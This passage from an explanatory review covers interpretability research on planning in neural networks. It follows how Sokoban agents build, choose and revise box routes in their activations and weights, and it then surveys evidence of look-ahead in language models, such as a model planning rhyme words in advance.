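When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the level, the activations still developed planned routes from boxes to targets, although in some cases the routes later faded. Routes also formed correctly on boards with five or six boxes instead of four. They grew forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, and in several places during the same tick, so the researchers compare the process to a parallel search from both ends.

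This part of their evidence is mostly qualitative. The examples come from levels they built by hand to make plans easy to see, five for each kind of behaviour. The examples show that the agent can replace a bad route, but not how often it does so in ordinary levels or how often it fails. They also don't show whether replacing a route amounts to evaluating it against another.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evaluation more directly by searching their agent's activations for the value of each plan. A probe on a whole layer explained 98% to nearly 100% of the variance in the agent's own estimate of its total future reward. But this probably reflects the length of the plan, because each future step reduces the reward and a probe can count the squares with arrows. Probes on single squares explained 41% to 79% of the variance, and when the researchers inspected the output of these probes,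 they could not find separate values for separate plans. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. They may have missed a different kind of score.

### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affect the agent's behavior, using levels with a short and a long solution. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. In one set of levels, the agent had to choose its own path to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes stood next to targets, and the agent had to choose which way to push the fourth. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

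The edit is simpler than the one on the FAR.AI agent. The researchers replaced g, the vector of 32 activations at a square, with g + w_k, where w_k is the probe's vector for answer k. They added the vector for "never" at the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They repeated the short-route edit at every step, and the long-route edit until the agent or the box had passed the square. They counted the edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

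For comparison, they added random vectors of about the same length in the same places. These are the success rates, averaged over five trained probes and five random ones, with the standard deviation for the random vectors:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 27.8% (± 37.9) |
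| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% (± 13.9) | 30.9% (± 25.8) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

Random vectors work surprisingly often, and their success rates vary widely. Because only two routes are available, any intervention that disrupts the short one without confusing the agent may make it take the long one. The results on the agent's path are still clear, because the probe vectors work in at least 90% of levels at every layer. For the box's path, the third layer gives the clearest result, with 80.6% success against 4.1% for random vectors. The first layer gives the weakest, with 56.2%, less than twice the random rate. The 200 levels include each design in eight orientations, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 distinct designs would.

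Adding the "never" vector along the short route might act like building a wall there, in which case the agent would be responding to a different board rather than following a different plan. Bush and colleagues also tried leaving out this vector and adding only the direction at the start of the long route. Success fell in both types of level, but much more for the agent's path than for the box's. The box results are therefore better evidence that the direction itself steers the agent. They infer that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and plans box routes in another way.

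Edits also improved the agent's play. In 200 levels where the obvious first push would block a corridor, the agent solved none without thinking steps and most with them. Adding a single arrow, either for the agent to enter the corridor or for the box to move out of the way, let it solve levels without thinking steps. The edit supplied part of the plan that the agent would otherwise have needed several more ticks to work out. This result is harder to explain as general disruption, because a disrupted agent shouldn't become better at avoiding traps.

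At the second layer, the vector for the agent worked very well, but the vector for the box worked no better than random vectors. At the third layer, the vector for the box was much more successful than the one for the agent. The researchers suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its path and the boxes' routes around the second layer, then revises the boxes' routes in the third.

### Why the two groups' edits differ

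Edits to the agent's own path worked at least 90% of the time at Cambridge and 7.1% of the time at FAR.AI, probably mostly because the tests differed. In the Cambridge levels, the agent could take either of two paths, and the edits covered every square of the shorter one. At FAR.AI, Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time in standard hard levels, where the next push largely determines where the agent has to walk. In a simple level with one box and two equally good paths, editing the agent's directions controlled their agent too.

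The probes may also differ slightly. Taufeeque and colleagues define theirs as predicting the direction in which the agent will leave a square. Bush and colleagues tried this on their own agent and found the direction of exit harder to decode from a single square than the direction of entry.

The two sets of results are closer for the boxes' routes. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed their more precise edit to see any effect in the hard levels, so the simpler method would probably not have worked outside the handmade levels. The experiments show that the decoded box directions influence both agents, and that this influence is much easier to demonstrate when a level offers two clear alternatives than when the agent is in the middle of a hard puzzle.

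### When the plans appear during training

If the agent uses these plans to benefit from thinking time, the plans and the benefit should develop together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, a fifth of the total. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many extra levels, out of 1,000 of medium difficulty, it could solve with five thinking steps. How well the probes decoded the two concepts correlated strongly with the number of extra levels solved. Copies benefited reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode both concepts well.

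Almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so many unrelated abilities would correlate in this way. The researchers also made a more specific comparison, measuring how much each copy's decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks. Copies whose plans improved more during those ticks also solved more additional levels when given extra time. This comparison has the same weakness, but it links the benefit of waiting to improvement in the plan while the agent waits.

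In the FAR.AI agent, most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. On hard levels it increased a little until about 200 million steps and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly declined. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent got better at choosing when to pace, and so needed less help from the experimenters.

### Other networks and larger boards

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent that uses a ResNet, a deep network without memory. They also studied a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, a small version of Pac-Man in which ghosts chase the player through a maze of food. They take the results as evidence of planning in a second environment, though they describe the probing results as preliminary. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

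Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet of their own. A probe on all its layers predicted the directions of box moves with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the score for the DRC agent, and correctly predicted about 80% of moves 50 steps in advance. The ResNet has to compute its plan from scratch at every step, and the plan does not improve during an episode. It solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the DRC agent. A weaker agent's plan can therefore be almost as easy to decode, since the probe also predicts the agent's mistakes.

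The FAR.AI researchers also tested whether their DRC agent's procedure depends on the size of the training boards. The recurrent layers can run on a grid of any size, but the output layers that choose the action accept only 10×10 grids. The researchers replaced these output layers with a simple readout that predicts the next action at every square and combines the predictions. The modified agent solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within 10×10, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. These levels come from collections made for human players and vary a lot in difficulty, so the drop isn't due to size alone.

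One of the larger levels needed 128 thinking steps. On long zigzag corridors, the modified agent solved every board up to 15 squares by 15 and failed on anything larger, no matter how long it waited. The agent's learned procedure still extends well beyond the boards it trained on, which would be surprising if the agent had only memorised layouts.

The readout could be simple because the agent's third layer has four channels that represent the next move, one for each direction. Individual channels predicted the agent's actions about as well as probes that combined all the channels, so researchers can look for the plan in single channels and trace how the weights build it.

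## How a Sokoban agent's weights build and choose a path

Probes can show that a Sokoban agent stores a plan, but not how the agent produced it. Explaining that requires examining the weights that turn the activations of one tick into those of the next. Taufeeque and colleagues studied the FAR.AI agent in 2024 and found that probes were not enough for this. They could not rule out that the agent relied on heuristics covering several steps. However, the agent has only 1.29 million parameters, about 1% as many as Leela, so it is small enough to analyse in detail. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) labelled its memory channels by hand and traced how the weights between them construct a route.

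In outline, the agent places short pieces of route beside the boxes, the targets and itself, then extends them at both ends. When a piece runs into a wall, negative activations travel back along it and erase it. When two routes lead away from the same square, their directions suppress each other until only one remains. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpreting learned search* (2025), had "a transition model and value function" in its title. The published abstract uses the more cautious phrase "planning-like algorithm".

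### The channels that hold the plan

The agent's three layers have 32 channels each, 96 in total. A channel holds one number for each square, so researchers can display it as a picture of the level. Many of these pictures are offset from the board by a square or two, so the researchers first had to shift them. Some channels mark a planned move with a large negative number, so "positive" below means whichever sign marks a planned move.

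| Group | Channels | What a strong activation at a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave the square in a given direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave the square in a given direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's immediate move |
| Objects | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
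| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in all. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels by predicting each channel's activations from the current board and the moves that the agent and the boxes later made. For box-movement channels, these predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% for predictions from the current board alone. These channels therefore contain information about the future that one can't read directly off the layout. The labels fit the combined-path channels less well, with a correlation of 48%, not far above the 40% for unlabelled channels. The researchers regard all these figures as lower bounds, because a linear prediction from the moves that were made misses the routes that the agent considered and dropped.

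Most directions have several channels, partly because the agent represents upcoming moves separately from later ones. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. Suppose one box will move right across a square, and another will later move down across the same square. The agent represents the first move in a short-term channel for "right" and the second in a long-term channel for "down". A map with one arrow per square, like those the probes recover, can show only one of these moves.

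While the first move is pending, the short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel inactive at that square. Once the first box has gone, this inhibition stops and the downward move passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one. The agent's map of directions therefore contains some information about the order of moves, but not the step at which each will happen.

### Clearing the memory of a group of channels

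If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should perform worse when those channels lose what they accumulated over earlier steps. To test this, the researchers ran a copy of the network for one step on the previous board, starting from a blank memory, and gave the chosen channels the values from that copy. These values contained whatever the network can work out about the board in a single step, but nothing from earlier steps. Setting the channels to zero would have been a cruder test, because it would also have removed what they contribute to the current computation.

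| Channels that lost their longer memory | Fall in the solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% (± 2.8) |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% (± 2.4) |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% (± 1.9) |

The first intervention affects more channels than the third, so it could do more damage for that reason alone. The middle row compares equal numbers of channels, and losing path channels is still about four times as harmful. This may understate the difference, since the 22 path channels that keep their memory can hold copies of some of the same moves. So the agent stores most of what it needs from earlier steps in the path channels, though the 10.5% shows that it also keeps something useful elsewhere.

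### Starting and extending a route

The agent's encoder, the part that processes the image of the board, has no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could multiply its weights together with the first weights of each layer to get a single set of filters, each nine squares by nine. Many of these filters detect an object at a particular distance and direction, such as a target a few squares to the left. They produce the first activations in the path channels, next to boxes, targets and the agent. Because the filters reach four squares in every direction, parts of a short route can appear almost at once.

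Smaller filters then lengthen these pieces. A convolutional kernel is a grid of weights, here three squares by three, that determines how much the activations around a square in one channel add to another channel at that square. If a box will leave a square to the right, the forward kernel between path channels adds activation to the "right" channel on the next square, where the box will then stand. The backward kernel adds it on the square to the left, from which a push to the right would bring the box here. Other kernels add turns, so "down" on one square also adds some activation to "right" on the square below. The weights for turning are much smaller than those for going straight, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

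The forward kernels extend a route from a box, and the backward kernels extend one from a target. When the two meet, the box has a complete route. Bush and colleagues had seen plans grow from both ends in their own agent and compared this to a bidirectional search. The kernels are a mechanism for this growth, at least in the FAR.AI agent.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as part of a transition model, or world model. That is a fair description for a single box's position, because the weights encode that a push to the right moves the box one square to the right. But a full transition model would return the new state of the whole board, including the positions of the agent and every box. The agent handles each box's route separately and has no such unified state, so it can plan a route for one box that another box makes impossible. Some other mechanism then has to remove the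 conflict.

The kernels do not add to an activation directly. At every square, each channel has three intermediate values, i, j and o, which the layer computes from the encoded board and from nearby activations in its own previous state and in the layer before it. If h is the channel's new activation, then approximately

h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)

where μ is a constant. The values i and o lie between −1 and 1, and j lies between 0 and 1. A j near zero can keep a move out of a channel, as in the transfer from long-term to short-term channels. A negative o reverses the sign of the activation, which is important at walls.

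The formula replaces a second memory in the full equations with its average. When the researchers made this replacement at the start of every step, the agent's solve rate fell by about 21%. Replacing i, j or o with its average left the agent unable to solve any level. The formula is therefore good enough to follow the main mechanism, but it omits something the agent uses on a substantial minority of levels.

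### Two equally good routes

To show how the agent chooses, the researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Each step has three ticks, numbered 0 to 2. By tick 1 of step 0, the encoder has made parts of both routes visible, and the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active on the box's square.

Over the following ticks, the straight kernels lengthen both routes and the turning kernels extend them round the corner. At tick 2 of step 1, four ticks after the tie, "down" wins on the box's square. The routes keep growing until tick 1 of step 2, and each stops where it reaches the target or an obstacle. The kernels that lengthen the routes also spread the result of the choice along them, which stabilises the winning route and weakens the other.

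The agent chooses between competing directions through the weights between its short-term channels for box moves. On average, a channel for one direction strengthens itself and weakens the channels for the other directions at the same square. A small lead therefore grows until only one direction remains, a mechanism known as winner-takes-all. This mechanism doesn't apply to the long-term channels. If it did, a move planned for the near future would erase a different move planned for the same square later.

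The following numbers are invented to illustrate the process. Let d and r be the activations of "down" and "right" on the box's square. At each tick, they change as follows, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1:

new d = 1.5d − 0.6r

new r = 1.4r − 0.6d

| Tick | d | r | d without inhibition | r without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
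| 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two directions start equal, and "down" wins only because it strengthens itself slightly more, by 1.5 instead of 1.4. A similar bias in the real weights breaks the tie in the researchers' level. In the last two columns, without the −0.6 term, both directions rise to the maximum and stay there.

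The researchers removed the inhibition from the real network in the same way, by setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels for boxes to zero. In the intact network, the slightly stronger route took over during steps 1 and 2 and the other faded. After the ablation, both routes remained active. This is good evidence that the agent uses these kernels to choose between routes, because the rest of the process, including extending the routes, still worked without them. But the result comes from a single level with a nearly perfect tie, where inhibition is most clearly needed. In a level where one route runs into an obstacle, the agent may drop that route for a different reason.

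### Backing out of a dead end

The paper's main example of recovering from a mistake is a 20-by-20 level, twice as wide as the training boards. A route grows backwards from the target until it reaches a junction, labelled D1, where it can continue straight up or turn left. Because the route grows backwards, the box will later move down through these squares if the route goes up, and will arrive moving right if the route turns left.

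The kernels for straight lines have larger weights than those for turns, so "down" is much stronger than "right" at D1 and suppresses it. The route continues upwards to a wall at D2, turns, and reaches a dead end at another wall at D3. The correct route turned at D1.

At the wall squares near D3, the value o in one of the channels for pushing boxes right is strongly negative, which makes the activation there negative too. The extension kernels pass negative activations to neighbouring squares of the route, just as they pass positive ones. The negative value travels from D3 towards D2, against the order in which the route grew, and weakens the activation of "down" at D1. "Right" is then no longer suppressed at D1, and a new piece of route grows from there until it meets the piece coming from the box. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides of a conference talk by Taufeeque,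 Tucker and colleagues, shows that the route has reached the wall at D3 by tick 1 of step 5 and that the correct route is in place by tick 1 of step 9, twelve ticks later.

The turning kernels still give some support to the direction the agent rejected at D1, and that direction becomes active when the stronger one loses its support. The agent can therefore backtrack without a record of its last junction, which a conventional program keeps so that it can return there when it gets stuck.

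A simpler network had shown the same idea. The Alignment Forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes work done at FAR.AI in early 2023 on mazes without loops. In that network, negative values spread inwards from the dead ends. A junction becomes negative if every branch that has reached it is negative, and positive if any of them is positive. Once all the dead ends are filled, only the path remains. The author describes this work as the start of the research on the Sokoban agent.

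To test the explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues flipped the sign of the negative activations on the wall squares near D3. The agent no longer backtracked, and the finished plan ran through the wall.

The researchers then collected similar cases from many episodes, in which the activation on a planned square fell by more than half in one step, just after the activation on a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases (± 5.0) for long-term channels and 48.9% (± 3.3) for short-term channels. They expected a lower figure for the short-term channels, where negative activations also come from the inhibition between directions and from heuristics that keep boxes out of places where they would get stuck.

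Reversing the sign removes the negative message but also makes the neighbour give the planned square positive support, which may account for some of the prevented falls. Setting the neighbour to zero would have been a cleaner test. The long-term result is still high enough to suggest that the D3 example is typical of how the agent drops distant parts of a plan. For the next few moves, the same mechanism explains at most about half the cases.

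### From the plan to the next step

The boxes' routes also determine most of the agent's own path. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so one kernel copies the "down" activations for boxes into a channel for the agent, moved up by one square. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent to the place where it has to start pushing. The boxes' routes therefore come before the agent's path, as Bush and colleagues suspected of their own agent.

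Four more channels, one for each direction, pick out the planned move on the square where the agent stands. Another four copy the strongest of these values to every square, and the output layer reads the action from them. After the agent moves, the new image shows it on a different square. The encoder's filters respond to the agent and the boxes with the opposite sign to the plan, so these responses erase the route on each square that the agent or a box moves onto.

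### Editing channels instead of probe directions

Once the researchers knew which channels hold the plan, they could edit those channels directly and compare the results with the earlier probe-based edits. They collected 10,000 moments of play from Sokoban levels and altered the network's activations to make the agent take a different action than it was about to take. They counted a moment as a success if they could produce any of the alternative actions, as in the best results for the probes.

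| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% (± 2.1) |
| Direction of the probe for box movement | 82.5% (± 2.5) |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% (± 2.1) |
| Direction of the probe for agent movement | 20.7% (± 0.7) |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% (± 1.9) |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% (± 0.4) |
| Next-action channels, copied across the grid | 99.7% (± 0.2) |

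The results in the last two rows are the least surprising because those channels contain only the immediate move and sit just before the output. Changing them is almost the same as changing the action itself. The results for the path channels are more informative because the contents of those channels still have to pass through the rest of the network.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the representation the probes found predicts the agent's moves but is not the one that causes them. In their view, the probes gave weight both to the path channels and to other channels that are only correlated with them. Training a probe only to predict does not require it to distinguish the two.

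A made-up example shows how this can spoil an edit. Suppose channels A and B usually rise together, but only A affects the agent's action. B is a slightly cleaner signal, so the probe learns the score 0.2A + 0.8B. The smallest change that raises this score by 1 adds 0.29 to A and 1.18 to B. The probe's output now indicates a different plan, but A, the only channel of the two that affects the action, has changed little. Editing A alone would avoid this problem.

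This explanation fits the results for the agent's movements, where editing the channels works more than twice as often as editing with the probe. The 53.2% probably underestimates the channels' influence, since they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box and the researchers did not restrict the test to those moments. For the boxes, the difference is less than four percentage points in the channels' favor, and the error ranges overlap. The probe results also come from a separate experiment with its own sample of moments. The box probe therefore seems to detect much the same thing as the channels, so "predictive, not causal" describes it poorly, though the phrase fits the agent probe much better.

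The comparison also helps explain why the earlier edits to the agent's own movements failed so often. The probe caused much of the failure, and this would have been hard to tell without the work on the weights.

### Why large boards defeat the agent, and a partial cure

The agent solves the level with the dead end at D3 when the level is 20 by 20 squares, but fails when the researchers enlarge it to 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. Similarly, it solves the zigzag corridors only up to 15 by 15.

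The reason is visible in the path channels, where activations weaken as a route gets longer. After 10 to 15 squares, they are too weak to extend it. The training boards were small, so the kernels never had to carry a route much further than that. If this diagnosis is right, larger weights should help, so the researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the agent's memory by 1.2, without retraining. The agent then solved the zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and the dead-end level up to 40 by 40, which has sixteen times the area of the training boards.

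The paper's main text credits the success on the 40-by-40 level to a factor of 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2. The appendix also shows that at 1.4 the plan gets caught in a loop, the agent cannot back out of it, and activations elsewhere on the board change chaotically from step to step. The correct figure is probably 1.2, since the appendix describes the experiment in more detail.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the factor might matter so much. Suppose each new square of a route gets 80% of the activation of the one before. After 15 squares, 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%, is left. A factor of 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activations grow as they spread until they reach their limit. A wrong route would then be as strong at its far end as at its beginning, and negative values might no longer be able to erase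 it. This simplifies the real network, which has many channels and limits the size of its activations, but it is consistent with a factor of 1.2 helping and 1.4 failing.

The experiment is a strong test of the account of the extension kernels, because the researchers used that account to identify a fault and repair it. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. The result for the path channels fits the explanation a little poorly, because the routes fade in those channels. Even with the best factor, the fading returns on much larger boards.

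In all results on large boards, including the dead-end example, the agent's own recurrent layers produce the plans, but the agent acts on them through the simple readout from the earlier experiments instead of its original output layer. The readout has 135 parameters, compared with about 800,000 in the original layer, and matches that layer's choice of action 77.9% of the time.

### When the structure appears, and in which networks

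The researchers followed the winner-takes-all pattern through training by comparing two averages over the short-term box channels. If s is the average weight from a direction to itself and c the average weight from one direction to another, their measure is

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

The measure equals 1 when directions strengthen themselves and weaken competing directions, and −1 when they do the opposite. For the first 10 million steps of training, both averages were close to zero and the measure was about −1. It then rose steeply and reached 1 at 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through the two-billion-step training run.

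The steep rise is partly a product of the formula, which gives exactly 1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, however small the two weights are. The jump therefore marks when the weights acquired the right signs. They kept growing in magnitude afterwards, to about 0.5 for s and −0.2 for c. But the pattern was in place within the first 70 million steps, when this agent gained most of its benefit from extra thinking time.

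To see whether another training run would produce a different algorithm, the researchers examined four more agents with the same design but different random starting weights. They grouped these agents' channels automatically, based on how well each channel predicted future moves. On the original agent, this method agreed only moderately with the manual labels for box and agent movement, with an F1 score of 73.7%.

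The researchers found between 28 and 36 channels for future moves of the boxes or the agent in the four new agents, some short-term and some long-term. The average kernels of all four extend routes forwards and backwards in straight lines. The inhibition between directions is slightly less uniform, and the researchers report its characteristic pattern for most of the networks. These similarities make it unlikely that the mechanism is an accident of one training run. However, the evidence for these four agents consists of their weights, and the paper describes no tests that removed the inhibition or reversed the negative activations in them.

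### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels make up more than a fifth of the agent's memory. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect the action only through the short-term path channels, because some of the short-term channels predict the next action almost perfectly. This evidence is indirect, since a channel can predict an action very well without being the only route by which other channels influence it. The unlabelled channels, which the researchers call heuristics, seem to matter more on difficult levels.

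Some of the agent's behaviour is also still unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Research on the path channels hasn't explained how it decides when to switch. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, but only if the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. A small change that should make no difference, such as moving the agent by one square or altering the shape of an obstacle, can lead it to choose a different plan, which isn't always better.

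The clear pattern of forward and backward extension appears in the average over many kernels. When the researchers displayed the individual kernels between "down" channels, many had the expected shape but most did not. The irregular ones may be noise that cancels out in the average, or they may have a function that nobody has identified. The account explains how a typical route grows, turns, and is dropped or chosen, but we cannot yet use it to predict, from the weights alone, which plan the agent will settle on in a hard level.

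## Rhyme words that a language model represents in advance

Leela and the Sokoban agents learned games in which the success of an early move depends on what comes later. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text, so its training does not directly reward it for setting up a good ending. If it still represents words it has yet to write, and uses those representations to choose the words that come before them, then look-ahead also occurs outside games.

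In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) found early signs of such representations in GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model. They copied the activations at a single token into a different prompt, optimised for this purpose, and recovered tokens beyond the next one with over 48% accuracy. A baseline that relies on which tokens often follow each other reached 20.1%.

### Preparation and by-products

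Decoding a later token from a model's earlier activations does not show why they contain that information. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token because it will help at a later token, even if it doesn't help predict the immediate next token. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to help at later tokens.

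To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues changed how a model learns. In ordinary training, an error at a late token also changes the computation at the earlier tokens that fed into it. If θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ_j is the prediction error at position j, training adjusts the weights according to

Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

where ∇ measures how a small change in the weights would change the error. The terms with j > i encourage position i to prepare for position j. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and kept only those with j = i. A model trained in this "myopic" way can still read information from earlier positions, but its training never encourages those positions to store anything for later use. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must be valuable for the task.

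They first built a task that calls for preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, and has to output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

When the switch is off (0), the answer is the current number. When it is on (1), the answer depends on the previous ten numbers, and a small network has trouble computing all ten sines at once. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to compute each sine as soon as the number arrived, and linear probes could read it at that position. With the switch on 30% of the time, the transformer's normalised error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which left a 90% chance that a given sine would never be needed.

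The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, both ways. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size, but some of it may come from adapting the models to myopic training after ordinary pre-training.

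Pre-caching differs from look-ahead. In the artificial task, the stored sine doesn't affect the present output or represent a later one. But a model that writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant" is looking ahead, and even myopic training would reward it for representing the noun, because it needs the noun to get the present word right. The small gap in GPT-2 is an average over all tokens, so something that happens once in a line of verse would barely change it.

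### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known example of look-ahead in a language model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

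The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only at the end of the line, where the word fits both the rhyme and the mention of a carrot. To check, they used a cross-layer transcoder, an additional network that imitates parts of the model using 30 million features, similar to those in the study of the chess network BT4. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. With the transcoder, the researchers could trace the output "rabbit" back to the features that had contributed to it.

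The trace led back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the rhyme of "it", the last word of the first line, had activated them. The "rabbit" features then promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line. They also contributed to the word "like" by promoting features that are active before comparisons. So the model appeared to be using the last word of the second line to choose an earlier one.

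Because the transcoder only approximates the model, the researchers tested this account by changing activations in the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the middle of the line changed to suit "habit" instead. They also suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at different tokens, one at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

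When the model regenerated the whole second line under these interventions, the line had a different structure that led up to the new word. The researchers injected features for "rabbit" and "green" on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model originally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

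After the edit, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which is strong causal evidence of look-ahead. An edit that only made "green" more likely would tend to produce the word immediately or at a random point in the line. The chess experiments produced no comparable result.

It is unclear how strictly the researchers counted successes for the 70% figure, since one of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming that it is common.

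### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the Claude study, later looked for the same effect in open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model's representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning). The representation must also cause the model to produce earlier words that lead up to the later one. This second condition, called backward planning, is close to look-ahead.

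The study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where it has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Accuracy on sentences that required "an" rose with model size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of them.

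In the successful model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made it worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five helped models that had failed. These changes had almost no effect on sentences that required "a", probably because a model can get those right by choosing the more common article.

The feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" mostly through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" feature while holding the model's other features fixed, its effect on "an" was much weaker.

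Some of the smaller models could work out the later word but did not use it properly to choose an earlier one. Given a sentence in which four of five dogs leave, they got the number right but the verb wrong, writing "there are 1 dog". This resembles Leela's forgotten puzzles, where information about a later step was present but did not determine the earlier step.

### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets and asked each model for the second line. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Its features showed that it rhymed by a different process from Claude's. It wrote most of the line with little sign of a planned ending. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line break caused it to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match, and it then chose a word with that sound.

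Replacing the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with those from another couplet led the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models to produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the stored sound affects a word several tokens later.

To test whether the models also chose earlier words to lead up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this edit. They then asked the models to finish both sets of lines while still steering them towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the edited lines led up to that rhyme, the models should have reached it more often from those lines. They reached it about equally often from both, so there was forward planning but little sign of backward planning. In a small minority of couplets, however, the larger models had features for a specific word shortly before a phrase such as "in the night",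 which may be a short-range form of backward planning.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested even smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no planning at the newline. In the experiment most like the one on Claude, the prompt ended at the newline after the third line of a poem, and the model had to write the fourth. Jacopin injected features for a new rhyme word at that newline and collected 8,640 lines across all conditions, including unedited ones.

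The injected word usually appeared immediately. With one set of features for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word "around", while none of the 720 unedited lines did. But the rhyme did not change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about" from the original poem. In Claude, by contrast, the injected word came at the end of a line that led up to it.

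The studies' different methods could explain some of this difference. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a rhyme the model had produced, while Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. A search like Jacopin's will tend to find features that make the model write a word immediately, and it could miss features that store a word for later.

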